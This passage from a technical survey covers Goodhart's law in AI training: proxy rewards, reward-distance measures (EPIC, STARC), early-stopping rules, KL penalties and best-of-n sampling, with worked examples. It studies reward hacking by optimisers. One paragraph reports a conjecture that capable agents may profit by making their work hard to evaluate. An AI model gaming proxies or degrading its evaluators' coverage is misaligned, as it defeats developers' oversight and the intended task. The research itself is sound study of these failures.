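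Wang and Huang's rule for predicting the direction of distortion is less reliable. They predict that the agent neglects an evaluated dimension if the evaluation gives it less than its true weight. But if the evaluation in the coding example gives tests half their true weight, with $\lambda=0.5$, the agent spends 69 units on them, more than the ideal 50, because readability has an even lower relative weight and effort moves away from it.

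Another of their theorems concerns agents with many tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 1,000 tools create at least 500,500. A developer who runs ten checks per tool could cover every dimension in the smaller system but at most 2% of them in the larger one. As tools are added, the share of dimensions checked tends to zero if the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang conclude that the harm grows too, but their proof doesn't show this, because the unchecked dimensions may matter very little.

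Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent would gain more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing more work. Past that threshold, making the agent more capable could leave the developer worse off. Their partial argument is that a weak agent gets large returns from productive effort, while a strong one has largely exhausted them, so at some point the returns from making work hard to evaluate should be larger. They have not proved that this happens in general. The argument also assumes that evaluators cover less of an agent's work as it becomes more capable, and that the agent can deliberately reduce that coverage. The theorem on neglected dimensions treats the evaluation as fixed, so it does not depend on the conjecture or these assumptions.

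### Changing the proxy or stopping early

Most of these results assume that the proxy is fixed and that the optimiser maximises it fully. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what happens if either assumption changes. If the optimiser has to leave the omitted attributes as they are, and the proxy values the other attributes correctly given those levels, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In a world that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, true utility then rises from 6 to 6.58. This condition is hard to meet because the optimiser has to hold many attributes constant that nobody has listed.

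Updating the proxy can also work. Suppose the world has a happiness of 4 and a beauty of 2. Giving up a little happiness then yields about four times as much beauty, so optimising a proxy that counts only beauty improves the world until both reach 3.32, when the designer should switch the optimiser off or replace the proxy. This works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy a lot of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, the worst case is so bad that the best choice is to turn it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. If the proxy always counts the most and the least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed, the world converges to the best state. The proof again assumes compactness, along with diminishing returns in value and non-decreasing costs.

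Neth replies that the designer would have to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to the true value, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth proposes, more modestly, to optimise until things seem to get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. The designer then only needs to tell whether the true value is rising or falling, though even that can be hard if the damage appears late or has other possible causes. People must also be able to switch the system off.

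*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also proves that limited optimisation can help. The agent starts from the policies that are best without any special knowledge, and pays a KL penalty for moving away from them. If some of those starting policies are better than others in some possible worlds, then for any positive information budget there is a proxy and a level of optimisation pressure that beat the contemporary value. The four answers behave this way under the Boltzmann optimiser at moderate pressure. Cross and colleagues likewise recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the best-scoring actions instead of always taking the top one. But the theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, so a developer with a particular proxy still has to work out how far it can safely be optimised.

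## Measuring reward distance and stopping in time

How far a developer can safely optimise a proxy depends on how much it differs from the true reward. Measuring this by subtracting one reward function from the other and taking the size of the result can be badly misleading, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward by 100 gives a function that is far from the original but ranks all policies the same way. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are almost identical but rank policies in opposite orders. Researchers therefore first remove the differences that never affect the ranking and then measure what is left.

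### Differences that don't affect the ranking

Scale is one such difference. Another is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. For a coding agent, it might be the number of tests that currently pass, so the agent gains reward when it fixes a test and loses it again when it breaks one. Over a whole episode the additions cancel:

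$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can influence that. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Reward can also be redistributed among an action's possible next states, provided its expected value stays the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 for reaching them have the same effect on the expected return as rewards of 1 and 1. In a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution.

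### EPIC and STARC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It replaces each reward with a standard version,

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward, it also subtracts $\gamma\Phi(s')$ through the first term in the expectation. The other terms cancel the rest, so a reward and its shaped version have the same standard version. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect anti-correlation.

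This distance limits the regret of the proxy's optimal policy. Suppose that neither reward's optimal policy ever makes a transition more than $K$ times as likely as it is under the coverage distribution. Then, with returns that omit the factor $(1-\gamma)$, the regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\tilde R).$$

The constant $K$ is large when the coverage distribution gives little weight to answers the optimised policy will often give. In the four-answer example, using the base policy as the coverage distribution gives a distance of 0.25. But the policy that maximises the proxy always answers d, which the base policy does once in a thousand answers, so $K$ is 1,000. Weighting the four answers equally raises the distance to 0.91 but reduces $K$ to 4. The product of distance and $K$ falls from 248 to 3.7, although both regret bounds still exceed 12, the largest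 possible regret.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a similar result for policies of the Boltzmann form, with regret that includes the KL penalty. The bound is $k/2$ times the variance of the reward error on the sampled answers, times the largest ratio between an answer's probability after optimisation and its probability in the sample. This maximum is taken over policies optimised for the proxy, the true reward and every blend of the two. If the sample comes from the base policy in the example, the ratio rises from 7 at $k=1$ to 991 at $k=10$, and the bound rises from 0.60 to 837.

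EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, so a developer can use it before knowing where a system will run. But it also compares rewards on transitions that could never happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions because they are unlike its training data. Their alternative, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics but has no regret bound.

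Skalse, Motwani and colleagues instead object that EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward function, which can be large even if all policies earn nearly the same return. In that case, a policy could have the largest possible regret and still satisfy the bound. A large EPIC distance also doesn't imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could guarantee this for every environment at once, since all policies have equal returns in an environment where the agent's actions have no effect.

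STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, fixes the environment and works in three steps. It removes shaping and redistribution, divides each reward by its size, and measures the distance between the results. One way to do the first step is to choose any policy $\pi$ and compute

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi_R(s)+\gamma V^\pi_R(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the next state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. With a single prompt and a policy that gives each answer equally often, this just subtracts the average reward. The true rewards 0, 1, 2 and −10 become 1.75, 2.75, 3.75 and −8.25, and the proxy rewards become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. After scaling both lists to length 1, the ordinary distance between them is 1.83, close to the maximum of 2.

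All STARC distances $d$ satisfy two regret bounds. There is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the proxy ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J(\pi_1,R)-J(\pi_2,R)\le U\Big(\max_\pi J(\pi,R)-\min_\pi J(\pi,R)\Big)\,d(R,\tilde R).$$

There is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for some pair of policies ranked this way by the proxy, the loss is at least the same expression with $L$ in place of $U$. So a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

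The guarantee's usefulness depends on its constants, which vary with the environment. For one prompt with four answers, $U=\sqrt2$ works. Suppose a proxy scores a and d correctly but swaps b and c, so its rewards for a, b, c and d are 0, 2, 1 and −10. Its distance from the true reward is 0.147, which limits the loss to 2.5. The largest actual loss is 1.9, which occurs when "always c" is replaced with a policy that gives b with probability 11/12 and d with probability 1/12. For the original proxy, the same formula gives a limit of 31, which is too large to rule out any possible loss.

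Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. They also estimated STARC distances from samples in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a shaped copy of the true reward, whose actual distance from it is 0, was estimated at 0.90 because sampling noise can only increase the estimate.

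### Policies as points in a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses a distance of this kind to explain why true return often rises and then falls. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. With four answers it is a tetrahedron, and each corner is the policy that always gives one particular answer. The projected angle between two rewards is the angle between their directions in this space, after removing any component that adds equally to every policy's return. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

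Steepest ascent moves a policy in whichever permitted direction raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy reward, so the true return also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches a face, where the probability of some action is 0 and can't fall further, so the path has to turn and follow the face. Moving along the face still raises the proxy return, but it may lower the true return.

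The proxy that swaps b and c shows this. Its projected angle to the true reward is 8.4 degrees. The path starts from a policy that gives each answer a quarter of the time and has three straight segments.

| What the path does | Probabilities of a, b, c, d at the end | Proxy return | True return | Cosine of angle between path and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.75 | −1.75 | |
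| Removes d | 0.30, 0.36, 0.33, 0 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Replaces a with b | 0, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.147 |
| Replaces c with b | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.073 |

Removing d and a raises both the proxy return and the true return. Once they are gone, the only way to raise the proxy return is to replace c with b, which lowers the true return. The cosine in the last column can never rise along a path of steepest ascent. If a later stretch gained more proxy return per unit of distance than an earlier one, a straight line from the earlier point would also have gained more than the earlier stretch, and steepest ascent would have followed that line. As optimisation continues and the cosine falls, the path turns further from the proxy's direction, so a drop in true return becomes more likely.

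To measure the drop, Karwowski and colleagues rescale returns so that the worst policy earns 0 and the best earns 1. The normalised drop height is the highest true return reached during optimisation minus the true return at the end. In the table it is $(1.33-1)/12=0.03$. The drop height can be positive even if the true return never rises during training. With the original proxy and the same starting policy, for example, the true return only falls, from −1.75 to −10, and the drop height is 0.69.

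### When to stop

Suppose a developer doesn't know the true reward but does know that its angle to the proxy is at most $\theta$. Consider a training step whose direction makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy. The worst possible true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy from the step, at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ to it. The true return can fall only if that angle exceeds 90 degrees. A step is therefore safe for every permitted true reward as long as

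$$\cos\varphi\ge\sin\theta.$$

The developer can check this from the proxy return and the distance moved. For a step from $\pi_A$ to $\pi_B$, the condition is

$$\frac{J(\pi_B,\tilde R)-J(\pi_A,\tilde R)}{\|\mu_{\pi_B}-\mu_{\pi_A}\|}\ge\|M\tilde R\|\sin\theta,$$

where $M\tilde R$ is the proxy after removing the component that is the same for all policies. Training should stop just before the first step that fails this test. In the example, $\sin 8.4^\circ$ is 0.146. The stretch that replaces a with b narrowly passes, at 0.147, and the one that replaces c with b fails. The rule stops training at a true return of 1.33, exactly at the peak.

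That success depends on knowing the angle very precisely. If the developer could only promise that the angle was at most 9 degrees, the threshold would be 0.156 and training would stop as soon as d was gone, at a true return of 1.03. If the promised angle was too small, the guarantee would fail, and the true return could fall as far as under full optimisation. The formula applies only up to 90 degrees, although the theorem allows angles up to 180. Beyond 90 degrees, even a step straight along the proxy can reduce the true return, so no step is safe. The published pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.

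If the proxy's gain per unit of distance never rises during training, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true return of any policy on the path. Otherwise, the optimiser may stop at a worse point, but the true return still can't fall before it stops. Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective for searching all policies, not just those on one path. It rewards movement parallel to the proxy's direction and subtracts $\tan\theta$ times the movement perpendicular to it. Any local maximum is also a global one.

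Stopping early can sacrifice true return, because the rule reacts to the worst reward within the angle while most of the others might still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues limit the regret at the stopping policy $\pi_n$ by

$$J(\pi^*,R)-J(\pi_n,R)\le\operatorname{diameter}(\Omega)-\|\mu_{\pi_n}-\mu_{\pi_0}\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\Omega$ is the polytope, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and both rewards have length 1. The diameter limits how much true return there was to gain, and the other term is the gain so far. That gain is correct only until the path first turns, because afterwards the path no longer runs parallel to the proxy. Even there the bound can be loose. When d has just disappeared in the example, the bound is 10.8 in the original units and the actual regret is 0.97.

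A developer who can obtain better information can resume optimising after stopping. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure in which the developer obtains a more accurate proxy and a smaller angle whenever the next step would be unsafe, and then continues. If the angle eventually shrinks to 0, the procedure ends at the true optimum. In practice, each update might require another round of expert judgements.

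### How often the drop occurs

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in four kinds of small environment: grids, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each one, they generated two random rewards and blended them in different proportions, giving ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. They varied optimisation pressure in two ways. One method gave the policy a bonus for randomness and gradually reduced that bonus. The other chose actions at random but increasingly favoured those with the highest long-term value.

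Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% had a positive drop height. This shows that the drop can occur without an elaborate environment or contrived proxy, but the percentage is weak evidence about rewards that people design, since random rewards have no intended relation to a task. It also counts drops of any size, and small ones were much more common than large ones. Drops tended to be larger when the angle was larger and when the agent gave more weight to future rewards. The number of states had no significant effect.

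Early stopping eliminated the drop in every case, although numerical failures left 320 data points without a result. However, it often lost a lot of true reward, with average losses of about 44% in the cliff environments, 30% in ordinary grids, 20% in trees and 10% in random environments. The median loss in random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss there. Among runs where full optimisation caused a drop, a fitted line suggests that early stopping gained true reward on average only if the drop height exceeded about 0.21. The line explains less than a quarter of the variation, so it can't predict individual cases. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping where avoiding a drop is essential.

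In these tests, the experimenters had generated both rewards and could calculate the angle between them. In real training, a developer would have to estimate it from expert scores or from the method that produced the proxy. Estimates from samples may be too noisy. The Reacher estimate of 0.90 for two equivalent rewards corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, and a rule using that angle would stop at the first turn of more than 37 degrees. Deriving a small angle from the learning method is also difficult. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies methods that infer a reward from someone's behaviour, and finds that very mild errors in the assumed link between behaviour and preferences can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

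### Angle or correlation

In the four-answer example, the original proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with the true reward under the base policy. Since a correlation is the cosine of an angle, this corresponds to about 29 degrees. The projected angle between the centred rewards, however, is 132 degrees, because it weights all four answers equally, while the correlation weights each by its base probability. Answer d contributes −12.4 to an inner product of −14.5 under equal weights, but only −0.02 to a covariance of 0.58 under the base policy.

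Each weighting predicts how a different optimiser begins. Steepest ascent through the polytope changes all probabilities without regard to how common the answers are. Starting from the base policy, it raises the probability of d and lowers the true return from the first step. The Boltzmann optimiser multiplies existing probabilities, so a rare answer stays rare for a while. The derivative of its true return with respect to $k$ equals the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. That covariance starts at 0.58 and reaches 0 near $k=1.8$, where the true return peaks at 1.44. *Better Call Reward* (2026) applies a related idea to a language model. It tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward during training and treats a drift towards 0 as a warning.

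The discussion of a blog post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, centred on this difference. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law concerns proxies that fail completely in new conditions, such as a bounty on dead snakes that worked until people began farming snakes, not proxies that are approximately right everywhere. One of the paper's authors replied that such a proxy and the true reward seem close only under the behaviour people had already seen, and may be far apart by the paper's measure. The snake bounty fits that description, so a developer can't infer a small angle from a proxy's good record on ordinary behaviour.

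Four of the proxies compared earlier show how much the weighting matters.

| Proxy rewards for a, b, c, d | Correlation under the base policy | Projected angle | Largest regret of any proxy optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 48° | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 1.5 | 0.90 | 99° | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0.90 | 113° | 12 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.88 | 132° | 12 |

Ranking the proxies by angle, unlike ranking them by correlation, puts the two dangerous ones last. But the proxy 0, 1, 2, 1.5 has an angle of 99 degrees even though its optimum is also the true optimum. The angle reflects the worst disagreement over any two policies, including pairs that a good optimiser would never choose between.

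The correlation is the better measure if training has to stay close to the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on true reward, for instance, combines it with a penalty for leaving that policy. If training could reach any policy, the angle is the better measure, and the stopping rule requires it. When there are many possible answers, though, weighting them equally can make the angle small even if the rewards differ on the answers that matter. Suppose the model could also produce 96 kinds of gibberish, each scored −10 under both rewards. The rewards are now the same for most answers, and the angle shrinks from 132 to 35 degrees, but always giving d is still optimal under the proxy. The STARC bound remains correct because its constant $U$ grows with the number of answers, so a developer can't judge an angle as small without calculating $U$.

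## Optimising a learned reward in a language model

When developers train a chat model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers, they usually subtract a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the base policy. They hope the penalty keeps the model's answers similar to the ones people compared, where the reward model is fairly accurate. The optimal policy under this objective has an exact formula, so we can work out how much protection the penalty gives.

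### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

With one prompt, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\tilde R(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

A large $\beta$ means a weak penalty, so $\beta$ measures optimisation pressure. Many papers use the same letter for the weight of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ here.

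To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta\tilde R(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta\tilde R(y)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\tilde R(y)=\frac1\beta\big[\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}+\log Z\big]$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\frac1\beta\big[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big]$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum. It is the Boltzmann optimiser from the earlier sections, with $\beta$ in place of $k$.

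| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Probability of d | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.007 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.029 | 1.80 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 0.085 | 2.01 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 0.211 | 2.19 | −0.55 |
| 6 | 4.51 | 0.669 | 2.67 | −6.03 |

Neither the KL divergence nor the proxy return changes abruptly where the true return starts to fall. The KL penalty is weak because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its probability under the base policy. At $\beta=4$, this ratio is 211 for answer d, which adds 1.1 to the KL divergence. It would add 44 to the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of the ratio itself under the new policy, minus 1.

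### Predicting the gain from base samples

A developer can estimate the effect of this training without doing any. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the fact that training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta\tilde R}/Z$, a factor that averages 1 under the base policy. The change in true return is therefore a covariance under the base policy:

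$$J(\pi_\beta,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)=\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\Big(R,\;\frac{e^{\beta\tilde R}}{Z}\Big).$$

In the four-answer example, the change at $\beta=2$ is 0.74. Answer c contributes 0.76 to this covariance and answer d contributes −0.30. At $\beta=4$, c still contributes about 0.75, but d contributes −2.24 and the total is −1.24.

A second formula gives the proxy's own gain. Multiplied by $\beta$, this gain equals the sum of the KL divergences between $\pi_\beta$ and the base policy in both directions, which statisticians call the Jeffreys divergence. The formula follows from taking the logarithm of the multiplying factor, $\beta\tilde R-\log Z$, and subtracting its average under the base policy from its average under $\pi_\beta$. Mroueh (2024) had proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$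 when the proxy's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. For a normally distributed proxy, the two results agree exactly.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 base answers per prompt were usually enough to estimate the proxy's gain, with more needed at high $\beta$. Estimating the true gain is riskier because a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no d. A developer whose sample lacked d would predict a true gain of about 1.27 at $\beta=4$ instead of a loss of 1.24. The paper's printed definition of the estimator also swaps the two rewards in one term, which matters when comparing a proxy with the true reward but not when both rewards are the same. The covariance formula above avoids this error.

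By the same approach, training on the proxy gives the policy from training on the true reward, with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{\beta(\tilde R-R)}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example the error on d is 13, so even at $\beta=1$ this multiplies the odds of d against the other answers by about 442,000. This factor grows exponentially with the error and with $\beta$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the resulting gap in true return as growing in the same way, but the gap levels off if true rewards are bounded, and here it cannot exceed 12.

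They also use the formula to analyse ensembles, which average several reward models. If the models' errors are independent and average to zero, the true return approaches what training on the true reward would give, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$ for $m$ models. The constant can be as large as $\beta e^{2\beta B}$, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward. With $B=3$ and $\beta=2$ that is about 325,000, so the theorem doesn't help a developer decide how many models to average. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the models share, so if every model gives d a reward of 3, the ensemble does too.

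### How rare the large errors are

With four answers, one can see which error matters, but a real model has too many possible answers to inspect one by one, so theorists study how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as the true reward plus an independent error and keep only the options with the highest proxy rewards. They call this a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation between proxy and true reward among these options falls to about zero, and a strong one if it becomes negative.

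Suppose that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy's error has an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. Selecting for higher proxy rewards raises the average true reward to 0.90, where it stays. An exponential error that exceeds some level exceeds it by 0.1 on average, whatever the level, so beyond a certain point a higher proxy reward carries no information about the true one. If true reward and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and true reward also tends to zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly.

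Power-law errors are worse because the higher the threshold an error exceeds, the further it exceeds it on average. For example, if the error's density falls as $x^{-5}$, errors above $x$ average $\frac43x$. Suppose only options with a proxy reward above 10 are kept. An option with a true reward of 1 then needs an error above 9, and its proxy reward averages 13 if it is kept. An option with a true reward of 0 needs an error above 10, and if kept it has a higher average proxy reward, 13.3, despite its lower true reward. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward rises, then falls back towards 0.5, its value with no selection.

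For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the correlation can turn negative once the selected fraction is near $\sqrt{r^{-2}-1}$, where $r$ is the correlation before selection. This fraction is the top 49% for $r=0.9$ and the top 14% for $r=0.99$. Selecting the top 1% safely would require $r=0.99995$. These figures assume that the true reward is bounded. If true rewards also follow a power law, the correlation may not turn negative until the selected fraction is much smaller, and if their tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation tends to 1.

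Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty doesn't solve this problem if the proxy reward of the base model's answers is heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of the reward exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. In that case, for any target return and any positive bound on KL divergence, some policy has a proxy return above the target and a KL divergence from the base model below the bound.

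One such policy raises the probability of a reward above a high level $t$ to $c/t$, which adds roughly $c$ or more to the proxy return. The KL divergence is about $\frac ct\log\frac{c/t}{p}$, where $p$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$. For $c=10$ and $t=10^6$, the KL divergence is about 0.0003 under a heavy tail with $p=t^{-3}$, and about 10 under an exponential tail with $p=e^{-t}$. Extreme rewards are common enough under the heavy tail that the policy hardly has to change to obtain them.

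If the true reward has a light tail, a KL divergence near zero also keeps the true return near the base policy's. The policy therefore barely improves on the base policy, but it need not do harm, despite the name "catastrophic Goodhart". The theorem shows only that such policies exist. $Z$ is infinite for a heavy-tailed proxy, so the penalised objective has no optimum at any $\beta$, and the result of training depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy return and the KL divergence both keep growing.

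They then measured the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal. It was unclear whether the larger model's rewards for random text were normal, but its rewards for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model also looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found only sequences with modest rewards that the chat model would almost never write. If a model produced the best of these 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

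This is reassuring only about one mechanism in two small models. The experiment measured the tail of the reward, which suggests but doesn't establish that the error has a light tail. The search also covered a tiny part of the possible text. A developer could remove the risk by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but clipping can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses if its profits were clipped.

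### Errors that depend on the true reward

The proxy in the four-answer example never exceeds 3, so it has no heavy tail. But its error depends on the true reward, since it overrates only the worst answer, and this makes optimising it disastrous.

If the error were independent of the true reward under the base policy, the factor $e^{\beta\tilde R}$ would split into $e^{\beta R}$ and $e^{\beta(\tilde R-R)}$, and the second factor would cancel from the true return. The policy would then earn the same true reward as one trained on the true reward at the same $\beta$, provided the averages involved are finite. In a related theorem, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true return without limit when the errors are independent and light-tailed and the true reward is unbounded. Their definition of a light tail includes the exponential distribution, for which $Z$ becomes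 infinite once $\beta$ is large enough, so the argument needs tails lighter than any exponential.

Independence between the true reward and the error is hard to believe in practice. Kwa and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments the true reward fell under heavy optimisation, even though reward models seem to have light tails, and dependence would explain this. They also show that natural weaker assumptions are not enough. Suppose that the true reward is standard normal, and that the error is normal with a variance of 4 if the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true reward, and the errors have light tails. But nearly all the highest proxy rewards come from options with middling true reward and large positive errors. The average true reward of the selected options tends to 1 (the paper gives 0) instead of growing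 without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of dependence. In one, the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Among options whose proxy reward exceeds a high level $m$, the average true reward is then about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the coefficient is 0.8 for independent errors, 0.71 for $c=0.25$ and 1 for $c=-0.25$. The numerator is the covariance of the proxy with the true reward, so any positively correlated proxy can be optimised as hard as one likes. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign because the true reward keeps rising, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected options tends to zero. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the outcome when tails are light. This holds for jointly normal variables, but the example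 of mediocre options with lucky errors shows that it doesn't hold for light tails in general.

In their other case, the true reward has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and options with low true rewards tend to have large errors. The errors follow a power law in which the chance of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-(s-1)}$ for $x$ above 1. Among options with a proxy reward above $m$, the average true reward is about $m^{-(s-1)}$. At $m=10$ that is 0.01 for $s=3$ and 0.001 for $s=4$, so the lighter tail lowers the true reward more. They call this outcome strong, meaning that the true reward falls to its minimum, a stricter condition than a negative correlation.

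The outcome can be even worse if the true reward has no lower bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the proxy's error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but a heavier tail at lower levels. Selecting for the proxy then drives the average true reward to minus infinity. A developer would not detect this problem by checking the mean and variance of the errors separately for good, average and bad answers.

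### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimise a proxy without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the base model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose that no two answers tie. An answer whose proxy reward beats a fraction $u$ of base answers wins if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, so the procedure multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$. This gives the chi-squared divergence

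$$\int_0^1\big(nu^{n-1}\big)^2du-1=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}-1=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1},$$

and a similar integral gives a KL divergence of $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. Mroueh proves that both are upper bounds under weaker conditions that allow ties. With the four answers and $n=1{,}000$, for example, the KL formula gives 5.9 but the actual divergence is 4.3. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimator that uses the base probability of the chosen answer instead.

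Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on the gain in true return applies here. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the proxy is $r$ times the true reward plus a part uncorrelated with it, apart from a constant. A policy whose chi-squared divergence from the base policy is $\chi^2$ can raise the average of the uncorrelated part by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. If $r$ is positive and the proxy gain exceeds that amount, the true return must have improved as well. The table applies this condition to a normally distributed proxy. Its last column gives the true return for the four answers, whose proxy isn't normally distributed.

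| $n$ | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Proxy gain | Correlation needed | True return, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.42 | 1.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.76 | 1.78 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.3 | 2.34 | 0.91 | 1.26 |

The required correlation rises with $n$ because the chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to $n$, while the gain grows only like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. A proxy with a lower correlation can still be harmless. If the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal with correlation $r$, the true gain is $r$ times the proxy gain at every $n$, with both gains measured in standard deviations. The condition is stricter because it has to cover every kind of dependence with the same correlation, including answers like d.

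For the four answers, the true return under best-of-n peaks at 1.79 with $n=13$, compared with 1.44 for the KL penalty at its best $\beta$. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most $n$, whereas the KL policy already multiplies d's by 29 at $\beta=2$. Best-of-n also uses only the order of the proxy rewards, so raising d's reward from 3 to 300 would not affect which answer it picks. It still fails with enough samples, and the true return is −5.59 at $n=1{,}000$.

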